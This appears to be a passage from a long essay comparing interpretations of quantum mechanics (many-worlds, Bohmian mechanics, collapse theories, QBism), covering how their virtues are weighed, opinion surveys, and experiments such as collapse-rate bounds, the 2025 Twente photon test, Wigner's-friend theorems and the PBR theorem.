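- Collapse theories, relativity: Tumulka's flash theory needs no preferred frame, but its particles don't interact.
- Collapse theories, outcomes: a localisation leaves a faint trace of the other result, which may or may not contain an observer.
- QBism, ontology: supporters do without a physical wave function, and critics say they save on ontology only by not describing the world.

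Callender calls the worries about probability in many-worlds, about tails in collapse theories and about Bohmian field theory "very serious". He still treats all three theories as live rivals, because he is comparing research programmes and hopes that each can solve its problems.

QBism has no poor ratings in the table, partly because it attempts less. In *What Does Quantum Mechanics Say About Reality?*, Gibney (2025) credits readings of this kind with avoiding faster-than-light influences, but notes that some of them give up on describing an external reality. QBism could therefore come first or last, depending on whether describing the world counts as a virtue.

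### Adding up the marks

Suppose somebody gives 2 marks to the best of the three descriptive theories on each virtue, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. They leave out economy of ontology, where even the order is in dispute, and for now they leave out reach into field theory. One reasonable set of marks is this:

| | Many-worlds | Bohmian mechanics | Collapse theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity of law | 2 | 1 | 0 |
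| Fit with relativity | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Account of probability | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Definite outcomes | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total if law and relativity count double | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Total if probability and outcomes count double | 4 | 7 | 7 |

With equal weights the theories tie, and changing the weights can put many-worlds first or last. The ranking also depends on the choice of rows. Many-worlds comes last on both probability and definite outcomes because in that theory every result occurs. If those two rows were merged, many-worlds would lead with 4 marks, and the others would have 2.5 each.

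Callender notes that the strengths and weaknesses of the other theories are similarly linked. Particles and collapses make probability fairly straightforward, but they also require new laws whenever physicists extend quantum theory to a new domain.

Adding marks also assumes that a lead in simplicity is worth as much as a lead in fit with relativity. The philosopher Samir Okasha pointed out in 2011 that without such an assumption, the problem resembles an election in which each virtue is a voter and each theory is a candidate. The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more candidates meets a few modest conditions, unless one voter always decides. Two of these conditions are that the rule must work for any set of rankings, and that its ranking of two candidates must not depend on how the voters rank a third.

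Okasha's way out is to use more information than rankings contain, by measuring how much better one theory is on each virtue and comparing these amounts across virtues. Solomonoff's formula measures simplicity in bits, but nobody has a formula for how many bits a definite outcome is worth.

### Callender's dial

Callender imagines a dial that sets how much theoretical virtue a theory needs to count as scientific. At the lowest setting a theory needs only to be consistent, so the hypothesis that a demon is deceiving everyone qualifies. Turning the dial up to require useful predictions, unity and simplicity rules out the demon hypothesis. Callender thinks a setting that most people would accept as scientific leaves biology with one theory, which combines molecular biology with Darwinian selection. It leaves quantum physics with four research programmes, three of which describe very different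 worlds.

Stricter standards might leave only one theory, but people disagree about which. Bricmont favours Bohmian mechanics for its clarity and explanatory power. The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross dismiss as irresponsible metaphysics any theory that treats standard quantum mechanics as incomplete. Callender finds this standard odd, since it would also condemn work by Einstein, de Broglie and Bell.

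Callender recognises that the image of a single dial is too simple. He says that the Everettian and the Bohmian disagree "on the nature of the dial", because the Everettian measures how much a theory covers and the Bohmian measures how well it explains. He prefers theories that explain results by particles or collapses, but he doesn't think he can prove an Everettian wrong. He also thinks the situation is far from hopeless, since a person can divide their confidence among three theories. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't settle how much confidence each theory should get.

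### Good reasons on both sides

Egg (2021), in *Quantum ontology without speculation*, draws the stronger conclusion that any choice between versions of quantum mechanics is speculative. He calls a claim about what exists speculative if the evidence doesn't settle the choice between it and scientifically serious alternatives. He points out that Wallace and Bricmont each argue that only one version is a reasonable choice, but they choose different ones. Egg infers that a person can have good reasons for either. He adds that choosing a theory doesn't settle what exists, because GRW itself comes in versions that differ on this.

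The inference needs a further premise, because two people can both have good reasons while one has much better reasons than the other. The conclusion would follow if nobody could compare the reasons, which is roughly what Callender thinks. But a disagreement between two philosophers doesn't by itself show that nobody can compare their reasons.

Egg's own remedy is the effective ontology he thinks the theories share, which includes items such as spin. Lopez (2024), in *Quantum Ontology without Textbooks. Nor Overlapping*, objects that an ontology built this way has too little structure to solve the problems that led people to ask what exists. On this view, answering that question requires some speculation.

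Wallace gives Egg the same reply he gives Callender, that covering field theory is part of fitting the data, not a virtue to weigh against clarity. Adding a row for reach into field theory to the table of marks would put many-worlds ahead, 6 to 5 to 4. On Wallace's view that understates the point, because Bohmian mechanics and collapse theories don't belong in the table until somebody extends them to field theory.

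The problem of weighing remains among the readings that use the unmodified equations, because many-worlds has no more reach than QBism and the others. Wallace accepts that if any of the others is viable, the evidence may not decide between it and many-worlds. Choosing would then mean weighing economy of ontology against the value of describing the world.

Wallace also denies that Bohmian mechanics explains more. He says that when Bohmians account for superconductivity, they either borrow the standard explanation and ignore the particles until the very end, or leave the quantum details unexplained. So he and Bricmont seem to disagree about whether Bohmian mechanics explains more, as well as about how much explanation should count.

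### What physicists and philosophers believe

In 2025 the journal *Nature* ran the largest survey so far of opinions about quantum mechanics. According to Gizmodo's *After 100 Years of Quantum Mechanics, Physicists Still Can’t Agree on Anything*, *Nature* contacted 15,582 people and 1,101 (7 per cent) replied. Gibney, who reported the results, says most respondents were physicists and that *Nature* asked which interpretation of quantum phenomena and interactions they thought was best.

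The latest PhilPapers survey of philosophers ran in late 2020. Its question on quantum mechanics, as listed in PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, was "Quantum mechanics: hidden-variables, epistemic, many-worlds, or collapse?" *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports that 1,785 of the 7,685 invited philosophers completed the survey. Only some of them saw this question, and the percentages exclude those who skipped it or said they didn't know enough. That leaves about 560 people, roughly half of those who would typically have seen it.

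| Answer | *Nature*, 2025 | PhilPapers, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% | Not an option |
| Epistemic readings | 17% | 12.8% |
| Many-worlds | 15% | 19.4% |
| Bohmian mechanics or other hidden variables | 7% | 21.9% |
| Collapse | 4% | 17.1% |

Another 32 per cent of the philosophers gave some other answer. The philosophers' figures count everyone who accepted or leaned towards a view, and a person could choose more than one. Hidden variables and many-worlds were only 14 people apart. Some respondents might have taken "collapse" to mean the textbook rule, and others GRW. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers accept the complaint that the options in many of their questions were neither exclusive nor exhaustive. In the same survey, 72 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards scientific realism, but no interpretation of quantum mechanics attracted a quarter of them.

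Earlier polls were much smaller. In one, published in 2013, the organisers of a conference on the foundations of quantum mechanics questioned 33 participants. MIT Technology Review's *Poll Reveals Quantum Physicists’ Disagreement About the Nature of Reality* (2013) reports that 42 per cent chose Copenhagen and 18 per cent (six people) chose many-worlds. About a fifth had changed their minds several times, and one said he sometimes did so several times a day. Nobody chose Bohmian mechanics, according to Science News' *Poll of quantum physicists shows agreement, disagreement and something in between*. Researchers who gave the same questionnaire at another conference concluded that the field contains sub-communities with quite different views, so a poll of one meeting may mostly reflect who attended.

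### What the disagreement shows

None of these surveys can show which theory is true, or even which arguments are best. Bourget and Chalmers say it isn't clear that philosophy tends to converge on the truth, so they don't offer their figures as evidence of which views are true. The respondents also chose to take part, and people with strong opinions may be more likely to reply.

Many respondents to *Nature*'s survey may not have weighed the virtues at all. Only 24 per cent thought their favoured interpretation was correct, and the rest considered it merely adequate or useful in some circumstances. Among those who chose Copenhagen, 29 per cent said the wave function is something real, which is hard to reconcile with Bohr's view. The physicist Renato Renner, quoted by Gibney, infers that many researchers use quantum theory without thinking deeply about its meaning.

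Almost half of the experimental physicists favoured Copenhagen, compared with 33 per cent of theorists and 20 per cent of those who had done research in philosophy or quantum foundations. This is some reason to discount Copenhagen's lead, since the people who have studied the alternatives most closely support it least. But people who find Copenhagen unsatisfying are more likely to take up that research, so the research may not have changed their minds.

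The surveys do count against the claim that the ranking is obvious. If the virtues favoured many-worlds by odds like 1024 to 1, and specialists could easily see this, more of them should have noticed by now. A supporter of many-worlds can reply, as Yudkowsky does, that most physicists follow a mistaken rule about new predictions, but then needs an argument for this that doesn't assume many-worlds is true.

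The respondents agreed more about the future of quantum theory than about how to interpret it now. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, a reprint of Gibney's article, reports that three-quarters expected a more complete theory to replace quantum theory, and 58 per cent expected experiments to help decide between the viable approaches.

### If another theory had come first

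Some critics say that Copenhagen became the standard view by historical accident. James Cushing, a physicist and philosopher at Notre Dame, argued in a 1994 book that Bohm's theory could have taken its place. De Broglie presented a version of Bohm's theory at a 1927 conference in Brussels. Wolfgang Pauli raised an objection that de Broglie couldn't answer convincingly, and de Broglie soon gave the theory up. Bohm answered the objection in 1952 by applying the theory to the measuring apparatus as well. Cushing argued that physicists could have found this answer in the 1920s. If they had, students would have learned about particles guided by waves, and Copenhagen would have been the later, unfamiliar alternative.

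In another essay, *If Many-Worlds Had Come First*, Yudkowsky similarly imagines a world in which physicists accepted from the start that superpositions spread to observers. Someone later proposes that all the branches but one disappear at random, by a law unlike any other in physics and with no experiment to support it. Yudkowsky expects nobody would take the proposal seriously.

These stories weaken the argument from popularity. A theory's adoption by physicists is evidence for it only if they were more likely to adopt it if it was true than if it was false. If the order of discovery determined which theory they adopted, they would have adopted Copenhagen whether or not it was true, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. But the stories can't support their authors' favourite theories, since a similar story can be told in which either one becomes the standard view. The stories also depend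 on physicists finding the first theory satisfactory, and those who started with Bohm's theory would soon have run into its conflict with relativity.

Most of the table doesn't depend on history. If Bohm's theory had come first, physicists might say that many-worlds removes the particles, not that Bohm's theory adds them. But many-worlds would still have one equation fewer, and Bohm's theory would still need a preferred frame. The row for field theory depends more on history, because thousands of physicists have developed the unmodified equations and far fewer have worked on the alternatives. More work might have produced a Bohmian field theory, but it would not have removed the obstacles that Wallace describes.

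History may have had more influence on the weights. Physicists whose textbooks taught them to calculate first and interpret later may care more about reach than about a clear account of what exists, and a Bohmian education might have given them the opposite priority. Someone who discovers that their weights come from their training has reason to be less confident in their ranking, but not to adopt someone else's.

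## Whether experiments can separate the rivals

If an experiment could decide between the theories, nobody would need to weigh their virtues. Collapse theories change the Schrödinger equation, so they predict slightly different results from the other versions of quantum mechanics, and physicists are already looking for the differences. Bohmian mechanics and many-worlds are harder to test against each other, although a 2025 experiment seemed at first to offer a test of this kind.

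### Heavier and heavier particles

If GRW or its successor CSL is right, a heavy enough object will stop showing interference even when nothing disturbs it. Physicists test this by sending larger and larger objects through gratings.

The largest objects to have shown interference seem to be clusters of sodium. In January 2026, Sebastian Pedalino and colleagues at the University of Vienna reported in *Nature* that they had observed it in clusters of more than 7,000 atoms. Each cluster had more than 170,000 times the mass of a hydrogen atom, while the previous record, from 2019, was about 25,000 times. The clusters passed through gratings made of ultraviolet laser light, with openings 133 nanometres apart. A cluster is about 8 nanometres wide, so the pattern could appear only if each cluster's wave passed through several openings at once.

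This is far from a test of the original theories. At GRW's rate of 10⁻¹⁶ per second for each particle, a cluster with 170,000 protons and neutrons would undergo a localisation about once in 1,900 years. CSL predicts more frequent collapses, because particles closer together than the collapse width of 10⁻⁷ metres reinforce one another, and the rate grows with the square of their number. At 170,000² × 10⁻¹⁶ per second, a cluster would collapse about once every four days, but it is in flight for only about a hundredth of a second. To test CSL with the same 10⁻¹⁶ rate and flight time, physicists would need objects with around a billion protons and neutrons.

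### Kicks and X-rays

Collapse would also disturb objects that nobody has put in a superposition. Each localisation narrows a particle's wave function, which widens its spread of momentum and so gives the particle a small random kick. In GRW the kicks would warm a gas of free protons by less than a trillionth of a degree a year. Nobody can measure that directly, but the kicks should have other effects.

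In 2020 Andrea Vinante and colleagues attached a layered weight to a tiny flexible beam and cooled it to a tenth of a degree above absolute zero. It shook no more than its temperature explained. CSL also predicts that ordinary matter should occasionally emit X-rays, because charged particles radiate when accelerated. Searches for this emission use detectors deep underground, where little else produces X-rays. The Majorana Demonstrator, a set of germanium detectors in South Dakota, found no sign of this emission in a search published in 2022. In 2025 the XENONnT collaboration, whose detector in Italy contains several tonnes of liquid xenon, improved the limit about a hundredfold and excluded CSL with its originally proposed parameter values for the first time.

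| Test | Highest CSL rate still allowed, for a width of 10⁻⁷ metres |
|---|---|
| Interference of sodium clusters (2026) | Roughly 10⁻⁸ per second |
| Motion of a cold beam (2020) | About 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per second |
| X-rays from germanium (2022) | About 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ per second |
| X-rays from xenon (2025) | Below 10⁻¹⁶ per second |

Experiments have ruled out some of these proposals and nearly ruled out others. Stephen Adler argued in 2007 that the collapse rate should be about 10⁻⁸ per second, within a factor of a hundred, so that collapse would already happen when light leaves a trace in photographic film. The cold beam experiment nearly rules that out. Roger Penrose and Lajos Diósi proposed that gravity causes collapse, and a 2020 experiment with a germanium detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy ruled out the simplest version, which has no adjustable number.

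Supporters of CSL still have room to adjust it. The X-ray limits assume that the random process contains all frequencies equally, up to X-ray frequencies of around 10¹⁸ per second. Without those high frequencies, it would produce no X-rays, and the best limit would be the one from the beam, which allows rates two million times GRW's. Supporters can also lower the rate. At GRW's rate, a pointer with 10²³ particles undergoes ten million localisations a second, so a rate a million times lower would still localise it within a tenth of a second. But a dust speck, which takes weeks to localise at GRW's rate, would stay in a superposition for tens of thousands of years. How low the rate can go depends on how small an object the theory has to keep in one place, and people can disagree about that.

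Searches that find nothing lower the odds of CSL gradually. Suppose someone spreads their belief in CSL evenly over the twelve powers of ten between collapse rates of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻²⁰ per second. Excluding everything above 10⁻¹⁶ removes eight of the twelve, so the odds of CSL against many-worlds fall to a third of what they were. Finding the X-rays would change the odds far more, because many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics both predict none. A loss of interference would be harder to interpret, because stray gas molecules and heat radiation also destroy interference. Physicists would have to rule these out before concluding that the Schrödinger equation fails.

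### A speed where particles should stand still

Bohmian mechanics in quantum equilibrium gives the same probabilities as the Schrödinger equation with the Born rule, so no experiment should be able to refute it without also refuting ordinary quantum mechanics. But in July 2025 Violetta Sharoglazova and colleagues at the University of Twente published an experiment in *Nature* that they said challenged Bohmian mechanics.

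The experimenters trapped photons between two mirrors, which makes them behave like particles with a small mass, and guided them along a channel towards a step in potential energy that was higher than their energy. A ball would turn back at such a step, but a quantum wave extends a little way past it, fading with distance, so a camera detects some light there. Beyond the step, a second channel ran alongside the first, and photons could hop across at a known rate J.

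The physicists used the hopping as a clock. A photon that has spent a short time t beside the second channel has a probability of about (Jt)² of having crossed. If it moves at speed v, it reaches a distance x after a time x/v, so the light in the second channel, as a fraction of the light in the first, should be about

(Jx/v)².

They measured the light in both channels at each distance and solved for the speed v. Beyond the step, v was close to √(2|Δ|/m), where m is the photon's effective mass and |Δ| is roughly how far its energy falls short of the step. Photons with less energy therefore seemed to move faster.

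In Bohmian mechanics, a particle's velocity depends on how the phase of the wave changes from place to place. Once the wave beyond the step has settled, its phase is the same everywhere, so the particles there stand still. The physicists also checked the phase by interference and found that it hardly changed. They concluded that the theory gives a speed of zero where they measured a nonzero one.

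Ye (2025), in *The measured speed in the evanescent regime reflects the spatial decay*, replies that the cameras recorded only how bright the light was at each place. Bohmian mechanics and ordinary quantum mechanics predict the same brightness. The speed comes from a formula that assumes the photons travelled steadily to x.

The equations for the two channels show how the same brightness can arise with nothing moving. The wave beyond the step is the sum of two patterns, one with equal amplitudes in the two channels and one with opposite amplitudes, and they fade at slightly different rates. The amplitude in the first channel is half the sum of the patterns, and the amplitude in the second is half the difference. Suppose that at some depth one pattern has faded to 0.50 of its original size and the other to 0.46. The amplitudes are then 0.48 and 0.02, so the second channel is (0.02/0.48)²,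 or 0.17 per cent, as bright as the first. At twice the depth, the patterns have faded to 0.25 and about 0.21, and the second channel is 0.69 per cent as bright as the first. Doubling the distance quadruples this fraction, as it would for a photon that had been moving steadily for twice as long. The v in the formula is ħκ/m, where κ measures how fast the wave fades with distance.

The clock also assumes that the hopping depends only on the coupling between the channels and the time spent beside them. Beyond the step, a photon's motion along the channels is entangled with which channel it is in, and this assumption fails in both ordinary quantum mechanics and Bohm's theory.

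Others reached similar conclusions. Drezet, Lazarovici and Nabet (2025), in *Comment on “Energy–speed relationship of quantum particles challenges Bohmian mechanics”*, find that the results agree perfectly with the standard guidance equation. Di Matteo and Mazzoli (2025), in *Critical reexamination of a recent challenge to Bohmian mechanics*, fit the data separately with Bohmian mechanics, orthodox quantum mechanics, and Edward Nelson's stochastic mechanics, in which particles move partly at random and have a speed that matches the measured one.

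Jan Klaers, Sharoglazova and Marius Puplauskis answered the early critics in September 2025 with *Reaffirming a challenge to Bohmian mechanics*. According to Ye, they describe a "bidirectional" model in which particles switch direction. If equal numbers move each way, there is no net flow, so the particles can have a speed without changing the brightness anywhere. Hrvoje Nikolić proposed changing the guidance equation instead. Ye objects that such models are built only to match v and lose the simplicity of the original theory. He also calls the standard guidance equation the only one consistent with quantum mechanics. That claim is too strong, because he accepts in his own supplement that conservation of probability allows other flows.

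Wogan's *Experiment that may or may not disprove Bohmian mechanics* (2026) reported in June that the controversy was unsettled, and in October Numerama's *La physique quantique en ébullition* (2026) still presented the experiment as a new blow to the theory. But the critics seem clearly right on the central point.

Their reply also gives a way to check any claim to have refuted one of two empirically equivalent theories. One can calculate from both theories what the instruments should record. If the answers agree, the conflict must come from a step between the record and the conclusion, in this case the inference from brightness to travel time. If the brightness had disagreed with Bohmian mechanics, it would also have disagreed with the Schrödinger equation, and so would have counted equally against many-worlds. Laudan and Leplin are right that an added assumption can make a theory testable,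 but the test counts against the theory only if its supporters have reason to accept the assumption.

### Particles out of equilibrium

Bohm's theory would make new predictions if some particles were not in quantum equilibrium, and Valentini is the main advocate of looking for such particles. In *Schrödinger's blunder created the quantum measurement problem*, he blames Schrödinger for keeping de Broglie's waves and throwing away the particles. The search he proposes would test whether that was a mistake.

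The entangled atoms from the discussion of the preferred frame show what might happen out of equilibrium. If both atoms start in the top half of their wave packets, the result on the right depends on which magnet acts first. In equilibrium only some pairs start this way, and the effect averages out. But if a source produced only such pairs, a physicist on the right who measured at an agreed time would find "down" if a colleague on the left had already measured and "up" if not. The colleague could then use each pair to send a message instantly over any distance.

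Valentini expects ordinary atoms to have reached equilibrium long ago. He suggests looking instead at particles that stopped interacting very early in the universe's history, and at the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the sky. The expansion of space could have slowed the approach to equilibrium at the longest wavelengths. The background varies slightly less over the largest angles than cosmologists expect, but this could be chance, because the sky has only a few independent patches that large.

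Nobody has found a violation of the Born rule. This barely counts against Bohmian mechanics, since someone who thought a search had a 2 per cent chance of finding one if the theory were true should lower its odds by only 2 per cent when the search fails. Finding a violation would count heavily in favour of Bohmian mechanics, because many-worlds and quantum mechanics with collapse both predict the Born rule for every particle.

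Del Santo and Gisin (2026), in *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem*, discuss two theorems about other ways hidden variables might be detected. Roger Colbeck and Renato Renner proved that no additional information could improve quantum theory's predictions, assuming, among other things, that the information is accessible at any time. The theorem doesn't apply to the particle positions in Bohm's theory because, in equilibrium, nobody can access them. The other theorem shows that if influences travelling faster than light but at a finite speed explained all the quantum correlations, people could use them to send signals.

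Experiments with pairs of photons 18 kilometres apart have shown that any influences between them would have to travel at least about ten thousand times as fast as light. A decisive test needs three or four separate parties. Nobody has done one, but Del Santo and Gisin think it is within reach. Such a test would not bear on Bohmian mechanics in its usual form, where the influences are instantaneous in the preferred frame. But experiments could refute a version that gave them a finite speed.

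### Undoing an observation

In 1985 Deutsch described a way to test whether observation ends a superposition. An observer in a perfectly sealed laboratory measures an atom in the state 0.8 (up) + 0.6 (down). The observer then writes a note that they have seen one definite result, without writing which, and sends it out. The note is the same in both parts of the superposition, so it doesn't destroy the interference between them. A physicist outside then reverses everything else that happened in the laboratory, including the observer's memory of the result, until the atom is back in its original state, and tests it with the magnet tilted by 74 degrees.

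As in the earlier examples of the tilted test, every atom goes towards the magnet's "up" if the Schrödinger equation held throughout, but only 54 per cent do if the observation caused a collapse. If there was a collapse, the probability of twenty atoms all going "up" would be about 1 in 200,000, so a short experiment would distinguish the two possibilities.

Bohmian mechanics predicts the same twenty successes. In that theory the observer's particles were in one part of the wave all along, and the reversal brought the empty part back. The experiment could therefore refute collapse at observation but could not show that both results had happened. GRW's prediction depends on the observer. If seeing a result displaced too few particles to cause a localisation, GRW would also predict twenty successes.

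No physicist could isolate and reverse a human being, so some proposals, including Deutsch's, use an artificial intelligence running on a quantum computer as the observer.

### Wigner's friends

Eugene Wigner described the same situation without the reversal. A friend measures an atom in a sealed laboratory and sees one result, while Wigner, outside, still describes the laboratory as being in a superposition. *Questioning the absoluteness of free choices when internalized in Wigner's friend scenarios* (2026) notes that the two descriptions don't contradict each other about what the friend saw. Versions with two laboratories lead to a contradiction.

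Daniela Frauchiger and Renner published one in 2018. A friend called Fay tosses a quantum coin and prepares an atom according to the result. Another friend, Frank, measures the atom's spin in his own laboratory. From outside, the two laboratories are then in a superposition of three parts with equal amplitudes:

(heads, down) + (tails, down) + (tails, up).

Wanda now measures Fay's whole laboratory, and gets "ok" if she finds the combination (heads) − (tails). Will measures Frank's, and gets "ok" if he finds (down) − (up). Anything else counts as "fail". They can reason as follows:

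- If Wanda gets "ok", Frank saw up. The two parts with "down" contribute 1 − 1 = 0 to her result, so only the part with "up" is left.
- If Frank saw up, Fay's coin landed tails, because no part contains heads with up.
- If the coin landed tails, Frank's laboratory is in the combination (down) + (up), so Will is certain to get "fail".

It seems to follow that Wanda and Will can never both get "ok". But the amplitude for that result is (1/√3) × ½ × (1 − 1 + 1), and its square is 1/12, so they should both get "ok" in about one run in twelve. The argument assumes that quantum mechanics applies to the laboratories, that every measurement has a single result, and that people can adopt each other's conclusions when those conclusions are certain.

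In 2020 Kok-Wei Bong and colleagues proved a theorem, known as local friendliness, in which nobody has to reason about anyone else's predictions. It has three assumptions:

- Absoluteness of observed events: if somebody observes a result, then, in the words of *Non-Absoluteness, Tracking, and Intersubjectivity in Perspectival Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026), it is "an event for all observers".
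- No superdeterminism: people can choose what to measure independently of the earlier state of the things they measure.
- Locality: a choice made in one place doesn't affect distant events.

Charlie and Debbie, in separate sealed laboratories, each measure one of a pair of entangled atoms and get the results c and d, each of which is +1 or −1. Outside, Alice can either open Charlie's laboratory and ask what he saw, or reverse his measurement and measure the atom in a new direction, with the result a. Bob has the same choice with Debbie, and his new result is b. In a run where both of them reverse, somebody has observed each of the four results. If observed events are absolute, all four are facts about that run, and

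cd + cb + ad − ab = c(d + b) + a(d − b).

In each run, one bracket is 0 and the other is +2 or −2, so the average total over many runs can't exceed 2. Nobody can observe all four products in one run. But if Alice's and Bob's choices are free and have no distant effects, the average of cd is the same whatever they choose, so they can find it from the runs in which both open the laboratories. They can find the other averages in a similar way. For suitable measurement directions, quantum mechanics predicts a total of 2√2, or about 2.83.

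Bell's theorem uses the same arithmetic. There, however, some of the four results belong to measurements that nobody made in that run, and a physicist can deny that such measurements have results. Here somebody saw every one of them. That makes the theorem harder to evade, but each version of quantum mechanics has something to give up:

| | Frauchiger and Renner | Local friendliness |
|---|---|---|
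| Many-worlds | Single results | Absoluteness of observed events |
| Bohmian mechanics | Fay's certainty, because Wanda's measurement brings back the empty "heads" part | Locality |
| Collapse theories | Quantum mechanics for whole laboratories | Quantum mechanics for whole laboratories |
| QBism and relational quantum mechanics | Adopting other people's conclusions | Absoluteness of observed events |

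There are other ways out. *Limits of Absoluteness of Observed Events in Timelike Scenarios* (2025) argues that an observation that somebody can still erase isn't a truly observed event, so c and d shouldn't count in the same way as a and b. According to *Adlam's Frame* (2026), the philosopher Emily Adlam holds that the isolation the experiment requires prevents the people inside and outside from sharing a frame of reference. Those who give up absolute results may have to give up absolute choices too, since *Questioning the absoluteness of free choices* uses a similar set-up to argue that people's choices aren't absolute.

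Bong and colleagues violated their inequality in 2020 with photons whose paths stood in for the friends, but few people would call a photon's path an observer. Del Santo and Gisin think that tests with genuine observers are far out of reach. A violation in such a test would refute theories in which the friends' observations cause collapse, but would not affect many-worlds, Bohmian mechanics or QBism. If the inequality held with perfectly isolated friends, that would count against all three.

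### What the PBR theorem excludes

Quanta Magazine's *A Strange Quantum Theorem Has Killed Einstein’s Reality* (2026) brought another theorem to a wide audience in November. It appears to be the Pusey, Barrett and Rudolph (PBR) theorem. Antipov names that theorem in a report published three days later, which also starts from Einstein and a red ball in the dark. Einstein hoped that an atom had a real physical state and that the wave function only expressed incomplete information about it, like a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain read by someone who hasn't yet opened the curtains.

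If that were so, the same physical state could sometimes occur with two different wave functions. Antipov compares this to drawing a card from either a pile of red cards or a pile of aces, since a red ace could have come from either. Pusey, Barrett and Rudolph (2011), in *On the reality of the quantum state*, prepare two atoms independently, each with one of two wave functions, which makes four possible combinations. Suppose an atom ends up in an ambiguous state, like the red ace, 10 per cent of the time. Then both atoms are ambiguous in 1 per cent of pairs, and those pairs are compatible with all four combinations.

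They then describe a joint measurement on the pair with four possible results, each of which quantum mechanics forbids for one of the four combinations. An ambiguous pair has to give some result, and its physical state doesn't show which combination the physicist prepared, so it will sometimes give a result forbidden for that combination. This contradicts quantum mechanics however rare the ambiguous states are, as long as they sometimes occur.

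The theorem therefore excludes any theory that combines three claims: an atom has an objective physical state, atoms prepared independently have independent states, and the wave function is only information about those states. Many-worlds, collapse theories and Bohmian mechanics all deny the last claim. *Ontology without states* (2026) describes Bohmian mechanics as treating the wave function as real but incomplete. The theorem doesn't exclude QBism or pragmatism either, because their supporters don't think the wave function is information about a hidden physical state. Pusey and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that people can take the wave function to be about possible measurement results instead. The headline about Einstein's reality is too strong, since many-worlds, Bohmian mechanics and collapse theories all describe a world that doesn't depend on observers.

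The excluded kind of theory can survive if the assumption of independence is dropped. Pusey and colleagues call the resulting models extremely contrived, but Del Santo and Gisin think the assumption is stronger than it seems, because it also implies that the atoms carry no instructions for how to behave if they meet later. Colbeck and Renner relied on free choice instead, though *Is the Quantum State Real?* (2014) describes their assumptions as less compelling.

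Physicists have tested the PBR predictions since 2012. In the latest test, according to Antipov, results from a 156-qubit IBM quantum processor contradicted the excluded models for most groups of neighbouring qubits, but less often for qubits farther apart, where errors and decoherence had more effect.

### Which pairs experiments can separate

The table covers experiments on slow particles, for which all the versions make predictions.

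| Pair | Can experiments separate them? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Many-worlds or Bohmian mechanics, and GRW or CSL | Now, for some rates and widths | X-rays, the motion of cold objects, interference of heavy objects |
| Models that PBR excludes, and all the others | Now | Joint measurements on independently prepared systems |
| Many-worlds or Bohmian mechanics, and collapse at observation | In principle | Reversing an observer's measurement |
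| Many-worlds, and Bohmian mechanics with some particles out of equilibrium | In principle, if such particles still exist | Violations of the Born rule |
| Many-worlds, and Bohmian mechanics in equilibrium | Not at all | |
| Many-worlds, and QBism or relational quantum mechanics | Not at all | |
| GRW with flashes, and GRW with a density of matter | Not at all | |
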